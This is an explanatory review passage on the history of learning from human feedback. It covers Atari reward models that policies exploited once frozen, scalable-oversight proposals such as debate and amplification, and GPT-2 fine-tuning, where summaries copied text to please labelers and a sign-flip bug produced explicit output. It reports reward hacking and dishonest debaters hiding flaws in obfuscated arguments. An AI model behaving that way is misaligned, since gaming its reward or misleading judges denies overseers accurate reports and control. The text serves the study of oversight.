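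About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. With demonstrations and the free comparisons, the policy reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert averaged about 33,000, and about 52,000 in Private Eye, where the expert averaged about 72,000. The policy beat the expert at Enduro and Pong, but the expert had lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

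Ibarz and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, the score in Enduro rose from 0 in 2017 to about 1,600, while the score in BeamRider fell from about 10,000 to 3,000. So a low score in 2017 did not necessarily mean that comparisons had failed to convey the goal.

The contractors did clearly worse than the synthetic judge in three games. They mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and their attempts to be helpful also caused problems. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalize, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In these cases the reward model had learned roughly what the contractors taught it,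 but their preferences differed from the game's scoring.

### What happens when the reward model is frozen

Ibarz and colleagues then tested the reward models separately. They took the model from their most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, since the reward model was already finished. But the new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed, because it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

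This is an early example of over-optimization in a learned reward. During the original training, people or the synthetic judge could penalize a loophole as soon as the policy began to use it. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevented it in Atari. But this prevention depends on the judge noticing the loophole, which is easy when the judge is a program that reads the real score and harder when the policy is hiding an error message.

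In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen test in simpler settings with synthetic comparisons. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced a better original policy but a reward model that was worse at training new ones. They argued that a well-trained policy fills the comparisons with good behavior, so the reward model learns little about the bad behavior that every new policy starts with. In a small two-room task, averaging five reward models removed the problem, apparently because the models rarely overrated the same unfamiliar situation.

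McKinney and colleagues argued that a method which yields a good policy but an unreliable reward model hasn't learned a reward function, but has only used one to train the policy. This makes no difference to someone who just wants a robot that does backflips. It matters more for Christiano's larger plan, because a reward model that works only alongside the policy it was trained with can't simply be reused to train a more capable system. Later work on language models added another safeguard, a KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started from.

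### How developers train agents now

By 2026, human comparisons played a smaller part in teaching AI systems to act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training with rewards that a program can verify, such as those for a correct math answer or code that passes its tests, as the dominant method for reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It describes human preferences as mainly a way to make assistants helpful and harmless.

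One reason for the change is the weakness that appeared in the Atari games. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that learned reward models are still vulnerable to reward hacking and have done little for hard reasoning problems, whereas a verification function rewards only answers that pass its check. But this is again a reward that a programmer writes, so it works best where passing the check is nearly the same as doing the task, as in a game with a score. The 2017 researchers blacked out the score to imitate tasks that don't have one.

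For those tasks, developers still need a judge, but it is often another AI model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, the purpose is to approximate human judgment at a much lower cost. The review's open questions are how closely the AI judge matches people and how its biases affect the policy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) takes another approach, drawing on experts for rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, and using these as the reward.

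## What the feedback was meant to lead to, and why the work moved to language

The reward model in the 2017 method learns only what people think of an AI system's work. That was enough to teach a backflip, which almost anyone can judge, but it can't help much with a long technical report, because few people can tell whether one is right. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for using AI to help people judge AI systems' work: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling.

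Suppose an AI system writes a 200-page report for a town council, concluding that the dam above the town would survive a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. The conclusion is wrong because a table on page 140 uses rainfall figures from the dry side of the mountain. A council member choosing between this report and one that warns of a collapse can't check either, and may well prefer the one that reads better. A reward model trained on enough comparisons like this will give higher scores to reports that read well.

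### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the person work with several copies of the AI system being trained. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy, and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer by itself, so its copies give better help in the next round.

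The council member might start by asking how much water the flood would bring and how much the dam can hold back. The question about water leads to others, such as which rainfall figures the report uses and where the gauge stands. Eventually the questions are small enough that a copy can answer each one from a single line of the report, so nobody has to read all 200 pages. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of use in mind, and one of their examples is asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document.

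Call the person $H$, the system $X$, and the team of both $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The team answers sample questions. For a question $Q$, the person asks a subquestion $Q_1$ and gets an answer $A_1$ from $X$, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then gives a final answer $A$.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining answers.
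3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of $X$.
4. $X$ trains to give those answers directly.

People contribute only to the first process. $H'$ reduces the amount of human work needed, as the reward model did in 2017, but it copies people's decisions rather than predicting which output they prefer. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward instead. That would be RLHF with a person and their AI helpers as the judge.

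They tested the version without rewards on five puzzles that have exact answers. In one, a rule $\sigma$ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the system has to say where item $x$ ends up after the rule has acted $k$ times. The team can look up a single move, and it splits longer questions in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

Once $X$ can answer questions about two moves, the team can answer a question about four moves by asking $X$ twice, and $X$ then learns to answer four-move questions directly. Five doublings take $X$ from one move to 32.

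The system learned to solve all five puzzles almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "person" in these experiments was a short program that already contained a good way to split each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

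The proposal assumes that a person with several copies of the system does better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, gives the system something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that human organizations often outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests, which the copies would not have.

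The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the right question. If the council member never asks where the rain gauge stands, the team gives a wrong answer and $X$ learns it. Mistakes can also compound. If an answer depends on four subanswers that are each right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time. If four such answers feed into a bigger question, all four are right only 44% of the time. In the experiments, the program output "?" when the subanswers contradicted each other, which catches some mistakes but not wrong answers that are consistent with the others.

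### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Debate trains an opponent to find the question that the council member missed. *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes it as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each system is trained to win. After training, a system can give its opening answer without a debate.

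In the dam example, the first system says that the dam will hold. The second says that it may not, because the rainfall table on page 140 comes from the dry side of the mountain. The first replies that page 152 corrects for this, and the second answers that the correction covers only snow. The judge turns to page 152, finds that it mentions only snow, and declares the second system the winner. The judge has read two of the 200 pages. The rules let both sides give the same answer, so the first system would have done better to warn about the dam too.

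The human signal is the judge's verdict. Training would take far more debates than people have time to judge, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a reward model to predict the verdicts, as in the 2017 experiment. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that trains to win should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the judge with a program $H$ that can do only a modest amount of computation. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system proposes solutions and the program only checks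 them, they can solve the class NP, which includes many puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. In a debate, the claim $q$ wins if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means the first debater can make an opening statement $x_0$ and answer any reply $x_1$ from the opponent with some $x_2$, and so on, until $H$ decides in the first debater's favor. With perfect play on both sides, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory, however long they take.

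To see how a weak judge can settle a huge question, suppose the report's flood level comes from a simulation with a million steps, and the judge can check only one. The first debater states the water level at the end and at the halfway point. If the final level is wrong, one of the halves must contain a mistake, and the opponent says which. The first debater then states the level in the middle of that half, and they keep halving in this way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

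Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. In these games, the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change that digit during the game, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

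This was a favorable setting for debate, because neither side could lie about a pixel and the judge had no opinions of its own. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A council member who is sure the dam is sound may ignore the evidence on page 152. They also acknowledged that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they relied on the opponent to expose misleading arguments.

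The opponent can do this only if it can find the mistake. This limit seems more worrying than the judge's prejudices, because a better judge wouldn't help. In the simulation example, the opponent has to know the correct water level at the halfway point, so it may have to run the simulation itself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras noted in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original theory assumed the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

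In December 2020, Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, described a related difficulty that became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong still can't find the faulty one. The judge then hears a detailed argument from one side, while the other can only insist that it must contain a mistake.

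### Recursive reward modeling

DeepMind's proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), stays closest to the 2017 method. It starts with an agent $A_1$ that learns a task people can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps people judge a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task. $A_2$ helps them judge $A_3$, and so on. Every agent trains by RLHF.

One of their examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. People judge the paper with help from another agent, which has learned to check whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately. For the dam report, the council might first train an agent to compare tables with their original sources, since people can check that work themselves. With its help, they could train another to check flood calculations. The council member would then read both agents' findings and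 score the report.

Unlike debate, this does not require anyone to win an argument. The helpers also have narrower jobs than the system they help to judge, which is not the case in the basic version of amplification. Leike and colleagues still considered it a form of amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

They assumed that a model can learn what people want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They admitted that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If the system's only output is "yes, the dam will hold", checking the answer is as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation helps, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

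But helpers can also make mistakes. If the agent that compares tables wrongly approves the table on page 140, the council rewards a bad report and the next agent learns from that reward. Leike and colleagues did not settle whether such errors would grow from one level to the next or whether training could reduce them. They also warned that if people forget to judge some aspect of the work, the new agent may handle that aspect in any way. They suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what the list omits.

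Reward hacking may be the most serious objection. Leike and colleagues called it possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, and reprinted the Atari results from the frozen reward models. Each added level gives reward hacking another place to occur. A reviewing agent trained on people's approval could learn to write reassuring reviews, which people would then rely on to judge the next agent. Leike and colleagues presented no new experiment with the proposal, and cautioned that it was a research direction with no guarantee of success.

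### How far researchers have tested these ideas

The evidence on debate was still mixed in 2026. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) was an early encouraging test. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds to the theory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) are more doubtful about debate. The paper on cognitive biases returns to the worry from 2018 about human judges. In its experiments, language models wrote debate speeches with the same evidence and conclusion but different styles of reasoning, which helps to separate what a debater argues from how it argues.

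AI-assisted evaluation has gone further in practice, but mostly in a simpler form. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, Amodei described Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which one copy of a model does a task and another copy judges whether the result follows a written list of principles. The AI replaces the human rater, whereas in the 2018 proposals it was meant to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The success of AI raters therefore doesn't show that the council member could now catch the error on page 140.

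### Why the proposals needed language

A policy can do backflips without explaining them, but all three proposals for harder tasks require people and AI systems to exchange explanations, questions and objections. In 2018, AI systems couldn't do this well enough. Irving and colleagues wrote that the dialogue systems of the time were far below human performance, so their debaters argued with pixels. The amplification experiments used artificial vocabularies of 10 to 30 symbols. Christiano and colleagues thought that imitating how a real person splits up a question might require a high-quality language model.

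Irving and colleagues tried debate in ordinary language by using people as the debaters. They built a website where two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. If the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and the honest player can then ask why there is no green above or below it. The researchers played only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against a player who knew the game.

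Amodei gave a similar reason for the slow progress of debate in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A person can judge a debate between two models only if both models are coherent enough, and he thought this required frontier models or, on some topics, more capable ones. He added that such methods were easy to invent and that most of the work was finding out what went wrong when people tried them.

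Language models also seemed useful for addressing a more basic fear, that powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, one of them recalled that this fear was common. A model that learns from human writing has to pick up much of what people leave unsaid, which makes it easier to tell the model what people want, though it doesn't ensure that the model will do it.

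### From a failed prototype to a language team

Christiano had turned to language before any of these proposals came out. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped him build a prototype that applied human feedback to an LSTM, an older kind of language network. Christiano recalls that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what came before, so it easily loses details from far back. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that June and which nearly all later language models use, can use earlier tokens directly.

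He had hoped to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a first language prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later judged both estimates about 2.5 times too optimistic. If he was counting from mid-2017, a one-year plan would have taken two and a half years, which fits with OpenAI finishing its first project on text in 2019.

Irving, who arrived around the time of the prototype, wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. According to Christiano, he and Irving both thought language was the most important area to study, but Irving was more convinced of it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Other people at OpenAI were building GPT-2 at the same time, so his team had to write much of the software for training and running large language models while the models were still changing. The team's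 first result was a version of GPT-2 that had learned from human comparisons.

Irving left for DeepMind in October 2019, and Christiano took over the team. Irving had wanted language models for safety research, and the journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he brought a memo to DeepMind in which he argued for scaling them up.

### Why OpenAI made its language models larger

Radford's first GPT model came out in 2018. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion. Amodei's website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with co-inventing RLHF. In the conversation recorded by Anthropic's founders, he said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

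He had said something similar in 2019, when he told Hao that his team wanted a language model that people could interact with and give feedback on, and that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Hao writes that he wanted to move beyond the simulated robots, found GPT-1 too limited for this, and worked with Radford to build a larger model.

In the founders' conversation, one of them also recalled that the safety team had worked on scaling because predicting trends in AI would help get the team, and safety in general, taken seriously. Amodei agreed. Some of this work led to the scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others published in January 2020. These are formulas that predict how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it.

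Amodei's other accounts have little to do with human feedback. He told Patel that he came to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, beginning with his work on speech recognition, where results kept improving with larger networks and more data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, encouraged this belief by telling him that the models "just want to learn". GPT-1 then convinced him about language, because Radford had shown that a model trained to predict text could learn many other tasks with a little extra training.

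In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei described "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", an internal document he wrote around the time of GPT-1. In it he discussed robotics and games as well as language, and argued that computing power, data and a few other ingredients matter far more than clever techniques. He told Midha in 2023 that GPT-2's abilities had motivated the move to GPT-3. GPT-2 could translate into French, though badly, after seeing five examples, and he saw no reason why larger models wouldn't continue to improve.

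Other people at OpenAI had their own reasons. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. Amodei had come to think that larger language models might be the fastest path to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should build them as quickly as it could but hold back their release, to give itself time to make them safe before competitors caught up. This is also a safety argument, but it is about staying ahead and would apply even without RLHF.

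The 2019 interview is the best evidence that human feedback was a real motive, since Amodei gave it years before ChatGPT made the effects of RLHF controversial. The debate paper supports him, because it named weak language models as an obstacle in May 2018, before GPT-2 existed. His later remark about "the whole reason" is harder to accept. The claim suits the head of a company that scales up models and presents itself as a safety company, and it conflicts with his other explanations. It also fits GPT-2 better than GPT-3. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, Irving's team had shown that human feedback could change what GPT-2 wrote, so OpenAI no longer needed a model more than a hundred times larger just to try the method on language. Debate still needed stronger models, but Hao's account of the decision to build GPT-3 is mostly about AGI and OpenAI's lead over its competitors.

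## The 2019 experiment with GPT-2

Irving's language team published its first result in September 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on people's choices between pieces of text. In two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts and news articles. The continuations came out much as the researchers wanted. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in most comparisons, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better.

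### From video clips to text

The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one. For each prompt $x$, GPT-2 wrote four outputs and a labeler picked the best. In 2017 people had compared only two clips at a time. Offering four outputs made sense because a labeler has to read a whole article before judging any summary of it, and a choice among four gives up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

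In an earlier version, labelers scored each output from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy's writing changed, much as Christiano had expected in his post on efficient feedback. Careless labelers were hard to catch, because if most honest scores are 7 or 8, someone who always answers 7 or 8 looks honest.

The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Otherwise, it would have had to learn language from a few thousand human choices. The researchers trained it with the 2017 formula, extended to four options. The predicted chance that a labeler picks an output is $e^r$ for that output, divided by the sum of $e^r$ over all four. The researchers scaled the rewards so that those for GPT-2's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward of 2 therefore means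 that the output scored two standard deviations above GPT-2's average.

The policy $\pi$ also started as a copy of GPT-2. It wrote an output, the reward model scored it, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy. PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy. Each run used 2 million outputs, and labelers saw only a small fraction of them. The researchers also tried using one network as both policy and reward model, but couldn't make it work because they had at most 60,000 labels to train the reward model and 2 million outputs to train the policy.

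### The penalty for drifting away from GPT-2

A policy that only maximizes a learned score can end up writing nonsense. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a program that had learned to recognize positive Amazon reviews. The policy soon responded to every prompt with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated 99.97% positive.

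To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, as Natasha Jaques and colleagues had done in earlier work on music and dialogue:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model it started from would produce the same output. If training hasn't changed the probability, the logarithm is zero and so is the penalty. The penalty grows as training makes the output more likely, and $\beta$ scales it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers call this a KL penalty.

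Suppose output A has a reward of 2.0 and a log ratio of 5, so the policy is about 150 times as likely as GPT-2 to write it. Output B has a reward of 2.3 and a log ratio of 10, so the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write it. With $\beta = 0.1$, A gets $2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and B gets $2.3 - 1.0 = 1.3$, so A scores higher. With $\beta = 0.03$, A gets $2.0 - 0.15 = 1.85$ and B gets $2.3 - 0.3 = 2.0$, so B scores higher. The researchers used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, so the Reddit policy could move further from GPT-2 for the same gain in reward.

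The policy that does best under this formula has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is GPT-2 with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. An output whose reward is 0.3 higher than another's gets a factor $e^3 \approx 20$ times as large at $\beta = 0.1$, and $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as large at $\beta = 0.03$. An output that GPT-2 would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very high.

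Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks, it is also part of the goal. The labelers judged only how happy or vivid a continuation was, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Two runs with the same $\beta$ could drift from GPT-2 by different amounts, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers chose a target for the KL divergence and had a program adjust $\beta$ to reach it. If the divergence was 20% or more above the target, the program raised $\beta$ by 2% and checked again after the next update. The target for happy stories was 10. Over a 24-token continuation, a divergence of 10 means that each token is, on average, about one and a half times as likely under the trained model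 as under the original.

### Happy and vivid stories

For the style tasks, the model took an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated the next 24 tokens. It had already undergone some supervised fine-tuning on books. Labelers made 5,000 choices for each style, all between outputs the model generated before reinforcement learning.

The researchers then tested the policies on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on each. The labelers preferred the trained policy to the untuned model 88% of the time for happy stories and 86% of the time for descriptive ones. More data barely helped, as policies trained on 20,000 choices beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time.

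Labelers also preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon program, in 77% of cases. The samples suggest why. One excerpt ends with a woman rising calmly to her feet in front of a man called Gunnar. The policy trained on the Amazon program continued with "I love this. I love this whole room," while the one trained on human choices had Gunnar smile at her and wait for her to smile back.

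The model did rely on smiling, though. The paper's appendix has three continuations for each of three excerpts, and for two of the excerpts, somebody smiles in all three continuations. In the one set in a police station, it is the constable each time. The repetition may get dull, but smiling fits the researchers' request for happy text.

### Summaries that copy

To prompt a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") to the end of each text, because Reddit users write this before summarizing their own posts. The policy then wrote up to 75 tokens. The main runs used 60,000 labels for each of the two datasets, and labelers kept judging new outputs while the policy trained.

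Labelers preferred the resulting policy to untuned GPT-2 more than nine times out of ten. They also preferred it to the human-written summaries, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers found that the policy mostly copied from the source text. On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences came word for word from the post, and on news articles, 98% did.

| Source of the summary | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate out of 30 (Reddit / news) | How often labelers preferred the 60,000-label policy to it (Reddit / news) |
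|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on 60,000 labels | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 labels | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 1% / 3% | not counted | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | all | not counted | 45% / 40% |

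In the last row, labelers slightly preferred a rule that copies the first three sentences of the text, and needs no training, to a policy trained on 60,000 of their judgments.

The policy copied selectively. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but did so for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so Ziegler and colleagues couldn't establish that the reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than to reward copying.

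The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the copying policy's were by far the most accurate. The models that used their own words often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that made them false. On Reddit posts, 26 of the copying policy's summaries were accurate, compared with 11 or fewer for each of the other models. These counts are rough because the samples were small, but that gap is too large to be luck.

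A copied sentence can still mislead, as in one of the published samples. A Reddit user argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with some voting machines, and uses "E.g." to introduce a made-up case in which a machine shows 120 votes and the official count is 100. The policy copied the case without the "E.g.", so its summary reads like a report of something that happened. The person who summarized the same post wrote that nobody knows what the problem is.

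### Why the labelers and the researchers disagreed

In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers wrote that they disagreed with the labelers' preferences and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

The labelers' instructions explain part of the difference. For Reddit posts, the only fault they named was including information that doesn't appear in the text, so labelers weren't told to mark down copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied from the text. Those summaries were accurate, so the labelers picked them, and training made copying more common. The KL penalty did little to stop this, presumably because GPT-2 already copied sometimes before tuning.

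But accuracy can't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries that were also accurate. OpenAI suggested that the labelers wanted to work quickly and had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking that a sentence appears in an article takes much less time than checking that a paraphrase is fair. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% of the time on news. But the researchers inferred the rule from the results and didn't report asking the labelers about it.

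The Reddit figure may also make the labelers look worse than they were. Reddit users wrote those summaries for their own posts, and some of them were joking. One long post about a singer has the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The labelers had good reason to prefer a copied sentence to that. The news summaries are more serious, so the 84% figure for them is better evidence of a real difference in standards.

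Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same output out of four:

| | Happy stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two random guesses | 25% | 25% |

Even the researchers disagreed with each other almost 40% of the time, so some of the noise comes from the task. An accurate summary may leave something out, a complete one may repeat itself, and people weigh these faults differently. On the happy stories, labelers agreed with researchers at least as often as with each other, as one would expect if they shared the researchers' standard but applied it carelessly. On the Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. This is only weak evidence that they shared a standard of their own, because the margins of error are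 wide (2 points for pairs of labelers and 5 for pairs of a labeler and a researcher).

More labels would average out careless errors, but they would not correct a wrong standard that the labelers shared. Similarly, more feedback would not have corrected the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

The real game score exposed the Atari policies that exploited a frozen reward model, but the copying policy did well with both the reward model and the labelers whose judgments it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who had trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to please them.

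Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on alignment research, praised the paper for using human judges because they seemed much more robust than any automated measure. But in this case, a simple automated count of copied sentences revealed copying that the human votes had not. ROUGE, the usual automated measure, did no better than the labelers at exposing it. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and copying the first three sentences of the text scored well on it too.

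This is a very mild example of misaligned AI. The policy wasn't hiding anything, and better instructions might have prevented the problem. The researchers could also read an article and its summary in a minute or two and see that the labelers were wrong, without needing debate or amplification.

### The night the reward changed sign

During the project, someone reorganized the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The policy was now training to write what labelers liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because a flipped reward also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting away from GPT-2. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, and the two flips cancelled out for that part of the formula. In effect, the policy was maximizing

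$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The policy therefore kept writing fluent English. The instructions for happy stories had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

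OpenAI never published the faulty code. *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, a video script posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that somebody may have deleted a single minus sign. (The paper's formula for training the reward model is also missing its minus sign, though the code must have had it right.) The script also describes a feedback loop in which labelers kept giving the explicit text low ratings, which taught the reward model to recognize it better, and the flipped sign then rewarded the policy for producing it. Continued human feedback, which had corrected the policy's mistakes in the Atari experiments, would have made them worse here.

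The script presents the incident as a warning about more capable systems. One reader replied that the actual harm was "some annoyed content moderators", which is fair. The cause was an ordinary programming error, not a mistake about what people want. But the bug showed that a reward model that has learned what people find offensive can train a policy to produce offensive text as efficiently as to avoid it.

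The labelers could have seen that something was wrong while the researchers slept, but they had no way to stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line.

### Labels within half an hour

The 2017 results had suggested that people need to keep giving feedback during training, so the researchers built a system to collect labels while the policy trained. Scale AI, a company that hires freelancers to label data, usually returned each judgment within about 30 minutes. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, paused the policy's training if the labels fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run.

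Collecting labels online made little difference to the stories. Policies trained on offline labels won 50% of comparisons against online ones for happy text and 48% for descriptive text. For summaries, labelers preferred the online policy 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The offline summaries were also often inaccurate. But the results varied a lot from run to run, and repeating a run with human labelers was expensive. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one trained on 30,000. The case for online collection is therefore weaker than it was in Pong.

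Collecting data online made the system harder to debug. A bug in any part broke all of it, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find the fault. The short deadline also made it hard to check the labelers. Scale mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used text from untuned GPT-2, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a bad labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality limited their results and that online collection had made the quality worse.

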